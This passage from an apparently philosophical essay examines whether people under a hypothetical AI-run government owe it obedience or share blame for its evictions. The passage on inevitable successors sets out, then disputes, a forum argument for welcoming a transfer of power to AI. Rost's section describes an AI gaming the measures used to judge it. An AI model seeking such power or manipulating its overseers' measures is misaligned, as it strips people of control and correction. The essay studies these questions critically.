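3. The residents have stayed, and they accept flats, loans and operations from the system.
4. So they have a duty to obey it.

David Hume attacked premise 2 in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He wrote that saying poor peasants consent to their government by staying, when they speak no foreign language and live from day to day on small wages, is like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and would have to leap into the ocean to leave. The objection is even stronger in an AI-run order, because people by definition cannot escape the system's decisions.

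Harry Beran replied in 1987 that people often bind themselves in order to avoid something terrible. Soldiers promise to lay down their arms so that the other side will not shoot them, and we usually think they should keep the promise. This is a fair reply to the view that a terrible alternative cancels every agreement, but the soldiers know that they are making a promise. The philosopher A. John Simmons thinks that silence or inaction counts as consent only if everybody understands that it does, it is clear how and when to consent, consenting is not difficult, and refusing would not do too much harm. A board meeting can satisfy these conditions when the chair proposes a date, asks for objections and hears none, but nobody asked the tenant for objections when he moved into his flat.

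Lea Brilmayer changes the example so that a window cleaner swings in and makes the same proposal to the board. Nobody objects, but the board has not consented, because he had no standing to ask for its consent. By the same reasoning, the system could not obtain consent just by announcing that everyone who stays agrees to its rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that where no authority exists yet, anyone may propose one, and people's silence might create it if they can object without fear.

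An AI system could perhaps gain the residents' meaningful consent by holding a vote every five years and reliably giving up power if a majority voted against it. The residents could then also overturn its decisions, so they would no longer be living in an AI-run order.

A vote at the beginning is a more promising basis for consent. If 60 per cent of residents chose the system ten years ago, knowing they could never reverse the choice, they consented to it. It is harder to see why their vote should bind the other 40 per cent, or anyone who was nine years old at the time. Locke also thought that nobody, even by consenting, can give a ruler power "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" the subjects. The system may not aim to make the evicted families poor, but it takes 100,000 from each of them without compensation and does the same to others the next year.

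### What people say they would accept

Surveys give some idea of how many people might agree to such rule. The Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of Global Dialogues, its series of international surveys. Just over a third thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, but hardly anyone chose to have an AI make their community's decisions.

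A poll for the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, found much more support. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a telephone and online survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, conducted from 31 October to 2 November 2025.

| Who answered | Proposal or statement | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| People in 69 countries | AI could make better decisions for me than my elected representatives | 36.6% |
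| People in 69 countries | An AI should make community decisions on my behalf | 3.7% |
| People in 69 countries | An AI should help me understand the issues while I decide | 49.7% |
| US likely voters under 40 | An advanced AI should control most public policy, in place of most lawmakers | 41% |
| US likely voters under 40 | An advanced AI should determine people's rights | 36% |
| US likely voters under 40 | An advanced AI should control the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths in war | 35% |

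Part of the gap between 3.7 and 41 per cent comes from the questions. The Global Dialogues participants chose their favourite among several ways of handling community decisions, one of which was getting help from an AI. The American voters were asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that the pollster first told them that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials and politicians, and then asked them to suppose that AI continues to improve. Both remarks make a yes more likely. Even so, 49 per cent opposed the proposal and 10 per cent were unsure.

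Heartland's Donald Kendal sees an "AI strong man mentality" among young people in the results. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist quoted by The Washington Times (2025), thinks they reflect dissatisfaction with human government more than faith in technology. The question's opening and the newspaper's breakdown of the answers both fit Wyllie's reading better. Support for AI control of policy was 55 per cent among conservatives and 28 per cent among liberals, and Kendal himself attributes the gap to conservatives' more cynical view of institutions.

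The Global Dialogues figures have limits too. The project recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding survey respondents, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. The project describes the exercise as a structured dialogue, not a representative poll of any country. Its summaries can also mislead. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that in 2025 the global public "consistently" thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, which sounds like a majority. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, also from the project, reports that 38 per cent agreed with that statement.

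Many of the same people would refuse AI rule over serious matters even if AI decided more accurately than humans. Asked to assume this, 70.6 per cent said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One widely supported explanation was that people should make these decisions because they have to live with them.

None of these questions was about giving AI power that people could never take back, so the surveys do not measure consent to an AI-run order. They come closer to measuring legitimacy in the sociological sense, which *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that it is exercised rightfully. Good results do not guarantee this belief. Abiri points out that although social media gave far more people a public voice, the public still questioned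 why a few companies should set the rules. Widespread belief is also not enough to establish a right to rule, since millions of people once believed that God had chosen their king.

### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart suggested in 1955 that people can owe obedience without having agreed to anything. If others restrict their freedom by following shared rules, and you benefit, you owe them similar restraint. Suppose a town stops watering its gardens in a drought so that the reservoir will last. A man who waters his roses at night takes unfair advantage of his neighbours, even if he never promised to join in and his hosepipe makes no noticeable difference. John Rawls developed the idea in "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play" (1964).

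In the invented country, the shop assistant gets her operation sooner because other patients wait their turn instead of bribing a surgeon. She therefore seems to owe it to them to wait her turn too, and more generally to follow the rules that make the system work.

Robert Nozick thought the principle of fairness would let people impose obligations on one another. In his example, neighbours find a public address system and take turns broadcasting music, jokes and news, each giving up one day a year. Nozick says that even if you have sometimes opened your window to listen, you have no duty to take your turn. Simmons explains why by distinguishing accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. A person accepts a benefit by trying to get it, or by taking it willingly and knowing where it comes from and what others give up to provide it. Most people merely receive benefits such as clean air and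 national defence, which reach them whatever they do.

Defenders of fair play answer that some benefits are too important for acceptance to matter. George Klosko thinks that people who get indispensable goods, such as protection from violence, through a joint effort owe their share. Housing and medical care are much more like protection than like the neighbours' jokes, which nobody needs, so this reply applies quite well to the system.

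However, the principle applies only to reasonably just schemes, and it creates a duty to the people who bear the burdens. In the invented country, these are above all the 5,000 families a year who lose their homes. If fairness requires anything of the residents who do well, it requires them to share that burden, perhaps in addition to whatever they owe for having benefited, and it would be odd if it also required them to help evict more families.

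Fair play also obliges people to contribute only their fair share, which may differ from what the rules require. If the system charges the shop assistant 300 a year and her fair share is 200, fairness does not explain why she should pay the other 100. Rawls later gave up the idea that ordinary citizens have a general obligation of fair play. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he relied mostly on a natural duty to support just institutions, which does little to justify supporting one that evicts people without a hearing.

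### Better decisions

The argument most likely to persuade people is that the system decides better than they do. Joseph Raz gave the standard theory behind this argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His "service conception" holds that authorities exist to serve the people subject to them by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

Raz's main test is the normal justification thesis. Someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to you by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons yourself. He added an independence condition, which limits this to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself. A team of psychologists might choose better friends for you than you would, but choosing your own is probably more important.

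Suppose a patient would choose the right dose of a drug six times in ten, and the system would choose it nine times in ten. She will lose much of the benefit of following the system if she overrules it whenever she has a hunch. Raz therefore thought that an authority's directive should replace a person's own judgment, not be weighed alongside it. But a specialist who is right 19 times in 20 has no such reason to defer. Authority of this kind varies by person and subject, and Raz doubted that any state has as much of it as states claim.

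A defender of the system can now argue:

1. A power has authority over people in matters where it passes both of Raz's tests.
2. The system allocates housing, credit and medical care better than the residents or their ministers would.
3. In these matters, a good result is more important than who decides.
4. So the residents, including the official, ought to follow its directives about them.

Even if this argument succeeded, it would not obviously cover the evictions. A directive replaces only the reasons that fall within the authority's scope. When a manager tells an employee which task to do first, the employee should put aside his own view about which is more efficient, but he does not have to ignore that the task is dangerous or immoral. The official might have to accept the system's judgement about which district most needs flats, but he could still object that a family is losing its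 home without a hearing.

Thomas Christiano raises a deeper problem by changing Williams's story about George, the chemist who opposes weapons research. In Christiano's version, the Nazis ask George to run a chemical weapons factory, and he accepts because he will be worse at it than anyone else they could find. Following their orders will slow production, which is what he has most reason to do. The case therefore seems to pass Raz's main test, yet it is absurd to say that the Nazis have authority over George. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that an authority must belong to a minimally just system of co-operation, and that the Nazis had authority at most in a few areas such as traffic regulation.

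The official who loses four notices is in a similar position. He has to follow most of the system's orders to keep his post and save those families. This gives him a reason to obey, but it doesn't show that the system has any right to his obedience.

### Knowing that the decisions are better

Raz also required that people be able to find out whether an authority passes his tests, since otherwise they would obey the right authority only by luck. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can meet this requirement. She argues first that if following an authority would help you act better, you have reason to treat it as legitimate, but not necessarily to believe that it is. This is a bit like climbing down a ladder because you have to get off a roof, without believing that the ladder is safe. The objection is fairly weak, because on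 Raz's view someone's authority consists in others having the right kind of reason to follow their directives.

Placani's other two worries are stronger objections in the invented country. People may be unable to compare the value of a better result with the value of deciding for themselves, and the idea of a better result may be too vague. If the system gives a woman a bigger flat two hours from her mother, it is not clear that she is better housed, let alone that the extra room is worth losing the choice.

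The problem grows with the difference in ability between the ruler and the people judging it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares a far more capable AI system with a central bank. Most people do not understand monetary policy, but legislators, with the help of economists, can judge the bank's record without following every step of its reasoning. They can check whether it has met its inflation target, question its governor and eventually appoint somebody else.

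Rost sees two obstacles to judging an AI ruler's record in this way. First, its decisions may change so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without them. Average income in the invented country has risen by a fifth under the system. If incomes in similar countries without such a system rose by a quarter, the system may have held the country back, or it may have prevented a recession that nobody else foresaw. Second, a very capable system can predict how people will judge it and influence the measures they use. If residents judge it by hospital waiting times, it could shorten them by refusing to put patients on the waiting list. Choosing a better measure may not help, because perhaps only the system can tell whether the new measure reflects what people care about.

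The argument does not depend on the system having bad intentions. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, that its mandate is limited, and that people have the formal power to override it. The system in the invented country has wider powers and nobody can override it, so the claim that it rules reliably is harder to check.

A defender might propose an experiment that divides the country into 40 districts and lets people run 20 of them, chosen by lot, for five years while the system runs the rest. If the system's districts did much better by standards that the residents had chosen beforehand, this would be good evidence for premise 2. But the residents would need the power to keep the system out of 20 districts and to collect records that it could not alter. Ministries could have run such a trial during the handover, but if they did not, later residents cannot easily run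 one.

Residents can judge some things without superhuman abilities, though. They may never know whether the system chose the best interest rate for small businesses, but they can see that 5,000 families a year lose their homes and receive nothing. The system's brilliance in other areas might make people slower to conclude that it is mistaken about the evictions, but they can still understand that the families get no hearing.

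Travis Quigley suggests a more modest attitude for people who think an authority usually decides well. They will probably do better to obey out of habit, but break the habit when something seems wrong, than to refuse to consider their own reasons at all. A patient could then take the dose the system recommends without studying pharmacology, and stop when it makes her faint. The official could also sign routine papers out of habit, but he ought to stop and think before signing a notice that evicts a family with a dying child.

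### Protection

According to an older argument, people may accept a ruler who meets a much lower standard than making good decisions. After the English civil war, Parliament's supporters executed King Charles I in January 1649 and set up a republic. The new government soon required people to promise to be "true and faithful to the Commonwealth of England, as it is now established", without a king or a House of Lords. Early in 1650 it extended this promise, the Engagement, to all adult men, and anyone who refused could no longer bring a case in court. Many people had already sworn loyalty to the king, so they had to decide whether they could honestly promise to obey the men who had killed him.

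In the pamphlet war that followed, the Engagement Controversy, Francis Rous argued that people could lawfully obey a government even if it had taken power unlawfully. Anthony Ascham added that ordinary people caught between armies can rarely find out who has the better claim to rule, and that they need someone's protection in the meantime. Thomas Hobbes wrote that he published *Leviathan* (1651) partly to show the mutual relation between protection and obedience. He thought subjects owe a ruler obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them.

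Ascham's argument that people should obey whoever actually keeps the peace suits an AI-run order in one way. If ministries hand over their decisions gradually, there may be no day on which power changes hands and no obvious usurper. A resident who wants to know who has the right to allocate housing may find only a long series of contracts and software updates. Ascham's advice to her seems sensible if the system is now the only thing that keeps hospitals open and flats occupied.

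Opponents such as the Presbyterian minister Edward Gee denied that merely possessing power gives a ruler any claim to allegiance. A traveller may hand his purse to a highwayman to save his life, but he does not owe the highwayman the purse. Hobbes held that a promise made out of fear can bind, which most people have found hard to believe. In his view, a man who promises a ransom for his life in a place without laws must pay it.

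Needing the system's protection is also a suspect reason to accept its rule when its arrival removed the alternatives. Suppose a company buys every hospital in a city and closes all but one. Patients have an excellent reason to go to the remaining hospital, but the company has not gained a right to treat them however it likes. A Hobbesian could reply that a sick patient can't wait for the other hospitals to reopen. This is true, and it can justify a resident who obeys the system today, but it does not justify the ministers who dismantled the alternatives or show that residents should not try to rebuild them.

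Hobbes allows exceptions that matter in the invented country. He says a subject may disobey an order to go without food, air, medicine or anything else he cannot live without, so a patient whom the system refuses a life-saving operation could try to get one illegally. The evicted families would have a weaker case, because Hobbes thought that people's property rights exclude other subjects but not their ruler.

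By the argument in *Leviathan*, the official would bear no responsibility for the evictions if the AI system could authorise them. Hobbes says that if a man has bound himself to obey a ruler, and the ruler orders him to do something wrong, the wrong belongs to the ruler who authorised it. But Hobbes also says that inanimate things cannot authorise people's actions. An overseer may act on behalf of a bridge, but his authority has to come from its owner or governor. An AI system is more like a living thing than a bridge is, and Hobbes wonders on the first page whether machines that move themselves have an artificial life. Still, if the system can't be responsible for the evictions, the official can't pass his responsibility on to it.

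### Inevitable or rightful successors

Even if AI systems were certain to take over, people could still affect when it happened and on what terms. So it doesn't follow, as some people think, that they might as well accept a takeover because it is inevitable. A separate claim is that AI systems ought to take over, or at least that nobody has good grounds to complain if they do.

The essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) is pessimistic about the hope that humans will stay in charge of an automated economy because they own it. It cites landowning aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power but became minor players or worse within 100 to 200 years. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and most of the growth went to new businesses that existing owners found hard to invest in.

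A commenter replying to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum agreed that humans would probably lose control, but did not think this would necessarily be bad. The commenter's reasons were roughly these:

1. Sophisticated AI agents would deserve moral concern, and might deserve control over the future just as human children do.
2. We should care about how individuals fare, not about which species holds power.
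3. Individuals can gain while their group loses power, as many aristocrats did when they became industrialists.
4. So people could reasonably welcome a gradual and peaceful transfer of power to AI.

Other readers disputed the essay's account of the aristocracy. One objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another answered that people notice the royal families that survived and forget the French kings and the Qing dynasty. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles in a population of 170 to 190 million, so we cannot infer how the typical noble family fared from the few who still live on their estates. Premise 3 requires only that many individual aristocrats gained, which is plausible. But those who gained nothing had other protections. A count who lost his land could still find a job, go to court and, in many countries, eventually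 vote. In an AI-run order, someone who loses his property may find no job, and no court can overturn the system's decisions.

Another reader asked whether this was "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over", and if so, whether the commenter would hand over all their belongings. Any conquest becomes acceptable if people may adjust their values until they are happy with their new rulers. The objection is a little unfair, because premise 1 restricts the argument to rulers who deserve moral concern, but the argument then depends heavily on whether AI systems deserve it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that no current system has the capacities that would make it a person in Rawls's sense. The same reader asked whether AI systems would include humans in their own moral concern, which people would want to know before giving up power.

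Even if AI agents come to deserve moral concern, the comparison with children supports something more limited than rule by AI. Children grow up to share power with everyone else, and none of them inherits the right to allocate all the housing in the country. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes a proposal to bring AI agents into the legal system with many of the rights that adults have, such as owning themselves and making contracts. Those rights would allow an AI agent to rent a flat, but would not by themselves give it the authority to evict other people.

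It also doesn't help much that the transfer is gradual and legal. Every eviction in the invented country is legal too. If a system can influence the law, its obedience to the law is a weaker guarantee that it respects people's rights. Slow changes can also be as hard to reverse as sudden ones.

### A kind master

Each of these arguments becomes more attractive if the system treats people well. Suppose it stops the evictions, compensates the families and never wrongs anyone again, although it could start again at any time. The residents would still be dominated in Philip Pettit's sense, and republican political philosophers like him regard this as a serious complaint.

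Pettit's usual example, in *Republicanism* (1997) and elsewhere, is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him and lets him do more or less as he pleases. But the slave still depends on the master's permission, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. Pettit concludes that freedom requires more than being left alone, and that where a state has to interfere with its citizens, they must share control over how it does so. Rost applies this to AI and argues that even a perfectly benevolent system would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it.

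The residents might behave much like the slave. A woman who needs a loan next spring may decide not to complain about her flat, in case the system takes complaints into account when it decides on loans. Perhaps it never has, but she keeps quiet because it could.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, not on whether they could. If the system would almost certainly never harm the woman, she is almost as free as if it had no power over her. This objection has some force, since nearly everyone walks past strangers who could push them into the road without feeling enslaved. But the woman could take a stranger to court, and passers-by might stop him, whereas her safety from the system depends only on its continuing to behave well.

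A different reply is that the system's designers could make it incapable of abusing its power. If residents could inspect and enforce the limits, it would dominate them less, but it would also rule them less. If the limits lasted only as long as the system chose to respect them, they would not bind it. Rost notes that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming an institution or replacing its officials. This may not work when the power comes from a permanent difference in ability.

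A machine can arguably dominate people. Pettit thinks that only agents dominate, so a flood that could destroy your house at any moment does not. But an agent in this sense need not be a moral agent. A system that pursues goals, predicts what people will do and changes its plans accordingly is much more like a master than a flood, even if it cannot understand that slavery is wrong.

All the residents can complain of being dominated, including the tenant with the better flat and the shareholder who receives a dividend, but this complaint does not outweigh everything else. A patient who would die under an incompetent human government could reasonably prefer a machine that dominates her but gives her the operation she needs. The republican argument shows that she would be giving up something of value, and that good treatment alone would not give the system a right to rule her.

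### Wrongs committed by a legitimate state

Even if one of the five arguments succeeded and the system were legitimate, the official would still have to answer for the evictions, because officials of legitimate states can be complicit in particular wrongs.

In 1942 the United States government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and held them in camps without charge. Many lost their homes, farms and businesses. The government had as good a claim to legitimacy as most governments at the time. An elected president had authorised the removals, Congress supported them, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave his home.

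While preparing the government's case against Korematsu, two Justice Department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, discovered that other government agencies had contradicted the claims about secret signals to enemy ships that the army had used to justify the removals. They wanted to tell the Supreme Court in a footnote. After the War Department objected, their superiors weakened the footnote until it revealed almost nothing, and both men signed the brief. In 1988 Congress apologised for the internment and awarded each survivor 20,000 dollars.

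Ennis and Burling were complicit by Lepora and Goodin's test. They knew that the army's claims were unreliable and contributed to a case that kept this from the court. But they had tried harder than their colleagues to do the right thing, which reduces their blame. This assessment does not depend on whether the United States had a right to govern in 1944.

Legitimacy gives officials a reason to carry out decisions that contain ordinary mistakes. A tax inspector who thinks a rate slightly too high should usually still collect the tax, because no government could function if its staff carried out only the decisions they agreed with. If the system were legitimate, the official could give a flat to the family it chose, even if he thought another family needed it a little more. But every plausible account of authority has limits. Locke excludes orders that deliberately impoverish people, fair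 play covers only reasonably just schemes, and in Raz's theory a directive does not replace reasons outside its scope. Taking 5,000 homes a year without a hearing or compensation is well outside what these accounts allow.

Similarly, not everyone who works for an illegitimate system is complicit in a wrong. If the system also sends ambulances to people who have had heart attacks, someone who keeps the ambulance service running is doing good, whether or not the system has any right to control it. The engineer's case is harder because the servers she maintains also issue the eviction notices.

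## Ordinary people who go along

The shop assistant signs her yearly declaration of support to keep her job, whether or not the system has a right to rule. Her signature alone causes no evictions, so if she shares responsibility for them, it must be because of the combined effect of millions of such signatures.

### The greengrocer's sign

*The Power of the Powerless* (Havel, 1978) describes a man in much the same position. Václav Havel was a Czech playwright whose work the Communist government had banned, and eleven years later he became the country's president. In his example, the manager of a fruit and vegetable shop puts a sign in the window with the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" He has no particular feelings about the workers of the world. Headquarters delivered the sign with the vegetables, everyone puts one up, and he could get into trouble if he didn't. Havel thinks the man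 is really using the sign to tell his superiors, and any informers, that he is obedient and should be left in peace.

The greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign that read "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", although it would be true. He can display the official slogan without that shame, because he can always ask what is wrong with workers uniting. Havel thinks the main use of ideology in such a system is to give everyone, from the greengrocer to the prime minister, a respectable excuse for what they do out of fear or ambition. If the shop assistant's declaration says that she supports the fair and efficient use of housing, she too can sign it without feeling she has humiliated herself.

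Hardly anyone reads the greengrocer's sign. A woman checking his window for tomatoes ignores the slogan, though she may have hung a similar one in her office corridor an hour earlier. But people know that such slogans hang everywhere, and they learn from them what everyone else is doing and what they had better do themselves. So the greengrocer and the office worker help keep each other obedient. Havel calls this the "auto-totality" of society, meaning that much of the control over the population comes from the population itself.

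Havel therefore regards both of them as victims and supporters of the system. They submit to a pressure that they also help to create. He thinks that responsibility rises with a person's position, so they are less guilty than the people above them, but that nobody escapes it entirely. Williams (2018), in *The Greengrocer's Kin*, finds throughout Havel's writings this seemingly powerless man who still shares responsibility for an unjust system.

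Declarations of support could have the same effect in the invented country. Suppose 60 per cent of adults privately object to the evictions but 98 per cent sign. An objector who sees only the second figure will conclude that at most one neighbour in 50 agrees with her. The shop assistant's own signature hardly changes that figure, but she and the other signers produce it together.

It is less clear that the figure helps keep the evictions going, since the system may not need people's co-operation as Havel's rulers did. But as long as the system depends on a few engineers, the signatures may persuade them that the public supports it.

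Havel makes his own government sound like a machine. He writes that its leaders were often only blind executors of the system's internal laws, and that an "automatism" stronger than any individual's will drove the system. He even calls the system itself the real accomplice. This was a metaphor, since people held every post in that system and many of them stopped co-operating in 1989. Like Arendt's phrase about the rule of nobody, the metaphor fits an AI-run order better than the government it described.

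Havel then imagines that the greengrocer stops putting up the sign. The authorities move him to a warehouse and cut his pay, he loses his hope of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into university. Most of the people who punish him do it for the same reasons he once displayed the sign. Havel thinks the refusal still threatens the whole system, because the pretence works only if everyone keeps it up.

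This seems exaggerated, since a government can survive a few people refusing to go along. Havel himself spent almost four years in prison from 1979, and the regime lasted more than six years after his release. His argument does show that going along affects other people, but not that the greengrocer ought to refuse. That depends partly on how much he and his children would suffer for it.

### Pretending and believing

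Many people who conform in public privately disagree. Czesław Miłosz, a Polish poet who served his country's Communist government as a diplomat until he broke with it in 1951, described them in *The Captive Mind* (1953). He called their practice Ketman, a word he found in a French writer's account of Persians who hid their religious beliefs from the authorities. A scientist who practises what Miłosz calls professional Ketman makes the required speeches at a congress so he can do honest research in his laboratory. He may be proud of fooling the people in power. But Miłosz thought that someone who acts a part all day eventually grows into it and can no longer easily tell it from his real self.

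The shop assistant's private disbelief is therefore a poor defence by itself. Her colleagues see only the signature, which affects them the same way whether or not she believes in the system. She may also find it hard to go on disbelieving. Every year she has to either think of herself as a coward or decide that the declaration is more or less true, and the second is much more comfortable.

Arendt was more disturbed by people who had not needed to pretend. In her account of Germany in 1933, the moral problem began with "coordination", when German institutions fell into line with the new regime. Terror raised no moral puzzle for her, because everyone expects fear to make cowards of most people. But during coordination, many public figures sincerely changed their opinions overnight and dropped lifelong friends. They had not brought the Nazis to power, but they were impressed by the Nazis' success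 and did not trust their own judgement against what they took to be the verdict of history.

Suppose that in the system's first year, before anyone has to sign anything, another assistant in the same shop volunteers a declaration of support and stops speaking to a colleague who won't. She is much more to blame than the woman who signs ten years later to keep her job, because she could have refused without losing anything and she helped create the pressure her colleagues later faced. A person who supports AI rule only because they think it is inevitable and want to be on good terms with the winner is making the mistake Arendt describes.

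People can also change their minds for good reasons. If average income has risen by a fifth, a former opponent of the system may honestly decide that she was wrong. Arendt's complaint applies to her only if the system's success in taking power persuaded her and she never looked at what it was doing with that power. According to Arendt, many early converts were soon disenchanted, and most of the men who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 had been connected with his regime in some way.

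### Coercion and dependence

In "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of defending an action. A person who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the action but denies that it was wrong, while a person who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies being fully responsible.

The shop assistant may have a justification. If her family lives on her wages and her signature adds almost nothing to the harm, signing is probably reasonable, and she needs no forgiveness. If the declaration instead required her to name a neighbour with a spare room, and the system then evicted him, the threat to her job would reduce her blame but would not make it right to inform on him.

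English law accepts duress as a defence only if somebody has threatened death or serious injury, and never accepts it for murder. The threat of losing a job would not count. Moral judgements can allow for degrees, since we can compare what a person stood to lose with the harm she helped to do. The shareholder would lose 8,000 a year if he moved his money to another company. If the shop assistant earns 15,000 and has no savings, she would lose far more by refusing and do far less good.

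A person can also feel unable to refuse when nobody has threatened her. Havel notes that the state could manipulate everyone's daily life more easily because it was the only employer. A system that allocates every flat, loan and operation has at least as much power over people. A man waiting for a heart operation, for example, would keep quiet about his neighbour's eviction without being warned.

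People who depend on the system in this way do nothing wrong by using the hospital, because accepting treatment harms nobody. Their dependence is a weaker excuse for the extra things they do to please the system, such as denouncing a colleague who has not signed. Some of them may fear a penalty that does not exist. But if nobody can find out how the system ranks patients, that fear can be reasonable even when it is mistaken, and it then partly excuses them.

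### The grey zone

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, wrote about people under far greater pressure in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986). The camp's administration gave some prisoners privileges or power over others. Levi called the area between the masters and their victims the "grey zone", which Perpetrator Studies Network's *Levi, Primo. The Drowned and the Saved* (2017) describes as a metaphor for moral ambiguity. The zone included prisoners who swept floors or washed soup kettles for an extra half-litre of soup, as well as the Kapos, who commanded squads of prisoners and could beat them, sometimes to death. According to Macmillan's *Individuals in Society*, Levi thought that he and almost all other survivors had entered the zone.

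Levi believed that the SS deliberately compromised these prisoners. In a passage quoted in SuperSummary's *The Drowned and the Saved*, he describes a strategy of burdening collaborators with guilt, which bound them to the camp authorities. He warned against judging them hastily and held that the system that had put them there bore the greatest responsibility.

Yet Levi did not think everyone in the camps was equally a victim or equally guilty. *The Drowned and the Saved (I Sommersi E I Salvati)* stresses that Levi still makes distinctions inside the grey zone, and asks readers to suspend judgement only for the Special Commandos, the prisoners whom the SS forced to run the crematoria and then killed, one squad after another. He was less lenient towards Chaim Rumkowski, who headed the Łódź ghetto under the Germans and ruled it like a small king. Levi saw extenuating circumstances, but he thought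 no court would have acquitted Rumkowski if he had survived, and he would not absolve him morally either.

*La “Zona Grigia”* points out that writers in many fields have borrowed the idea of the grey zone, often uncritically. The shop assistant does not belong there, because she risks her wages and not her life. But an AI-run order could bind people to it in a similar way. Suppose the system offers patients an earlier operation if they inspect their neighbours' flats and report empty rooms. A woman in severe pain might accept. She would then have some power over her neighbours, and after the first eviction she would also have a motive to believe the scheme was fair.

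Levi's approach seems right for her. Outsiders can judge the act and say that she should not have reported anyone. They should be much more hesitant to judge how much blame she deserves, since few of them know what they would do after a year of such pain. The people who designed the offer have no comparable excuse.

### Running a hospital under occupation

Some people who work under an unjust power claim that they are doing the right thing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian parliament made it a crime to take a managerial post voluntarily in the occupation's administration. *Maintaining Health Care in Occupied Ukraine* (Gross, 2025) examines how this affected doctors and hospital managers, 20 of whom had stood trial by February 2025. In one case, the chief physician of a health centre in occupied Melitopol had asked Russian officials for supplies, recruited staff, reorganised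 the centre's units and introduced Russian regulations. Prosecutors charged the physician with treason as well as collaboration. Sentences were five to ten years in prison at first, but many since July 2024 have been ten to fifteen.

The case for prosecution is serious. A working hospital helps pacify the population and makes the occupation seem normal. It may also treat soldiers, who then return to the front. A manager decides where scarce drugs and staff go, so he can help the enemy more than a nurse can. Some of the defendants also took better posts after colleagues resigned in protest, and punishing them may deter others from doing the same. An adviser in the Ukrainian president's office said the government understood doctors and utility workers who had to keep working, but would have no mercy on "collaborators in power".

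Gross accepts that Ukraine may punish treason but thinks most charges against health administrators are indefensible. The Geneva Conventions require an occupier to maintain medical services with the help of local authorities. They also allow local officials to refuse on grounds of conscience, and the official commentary says that those who stay should not fear later punishment for disloyalty. Gross therefore proposes a category called "humanitarian cooperation", which would be legal as long as the local population received adequate care. Managers would become criminal collaborators if they diverted so many resources to the Russian army that local care was no longer adequate.

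The argument for keeping hospitals open is convincing, since patients would suffer if every competent manager left. But Gross would also let managers send the Russian military whatever supplies remain once local people have adequate care, which is less convincing because those supplies could help prolong a war that kills Ukrainians elsewhere. A manager in Melitopol has to consider those people as well as the local patients.

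The trials also show how hard it is to judge coercion from a distance. The courts tried most defendants in their absence, and often relied on witnesses who said the defendants had not seemed to be under pressure. One court sentenced an eye doctor in Mariupol to life imprisonment for identifying wounded Ukrainian soldiers to the Russians, who then abused them. Gross thinks her duty was to protect her patients unless the risk to herself was very high, and criticises courts that do not examine that risk.

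Ukrainians tend to judge managers more harshly than the staff under them. In a 2023 survey, about a third of respondents would have given an amnesty to the heads of schools, hospitals and communal enterprises, while 58 per cent would have considered one for teachers, doctors and social workers. Gross's team asked 33 Ukrainian medical associations and journals what advice they gave people working under occupation. None of the 18 that replied had any guidance to offer, so people who are later judged for their choices may have had to make them alone.

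Later judgements can also be unfair when people imagine that nearly everyone resisted, because that makes it easy to condemn somebody who did not. *Doubtful Legislative Innovations*, an article on Ukraine's collaboration law, notes that most countries occupied by Nazi Germany took two generations to admit that the resisters had been the minority.

A manager who keeps the ambulances running in an AI-run order could use Gross's argument. The shop assistant cannot, because signing does not help treat patients, but she also has much less to justify. Gross's argument depends on a treaty that sets out what an occupier owes the population. No such treaty would bind the AI system, so the ambulance manager would have to decide for himself what counted as adequate care and when to stop.

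### Not knowing

The shop assistant might also say that she knew nothing about the evictions. This is a good excuse if they all happen in a distant region and nobody reports them, but not if she has deliberately avoided finding out.

Michele Moody-Adams, in "Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance" (1994), uses the old term "affected ignorance" for choosing not to know what one can and should know. A manager does this when he demands results from his staff but asks not to hear how they get them. She thinks people often do the same with the customs of their own society, refusing to consider that something they profit from might be wrong. In her view, we are too quick to excuse them by saying that their culture made them blind.

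Gideon Rosen is much more lenient in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If somebody does wrong because of ignorance, he is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
2. He is to blame for the ignorance only if it results from an earlier failure for which he is to blame, such as not asking an obvious question.
3. That earlier failure may itself result from ignorance, for instance because he didn't know that he needed to ask.
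4. So he is to blame only if, at some point, he did something that he knew was wrong.

We rarely know enough about a person's past to be sure this happened, so Rosen thinks we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone who acted from ignorance. One of his examples is a Hittite lord who owns slaves in a society where nobody has considered that slavery might be wrong.

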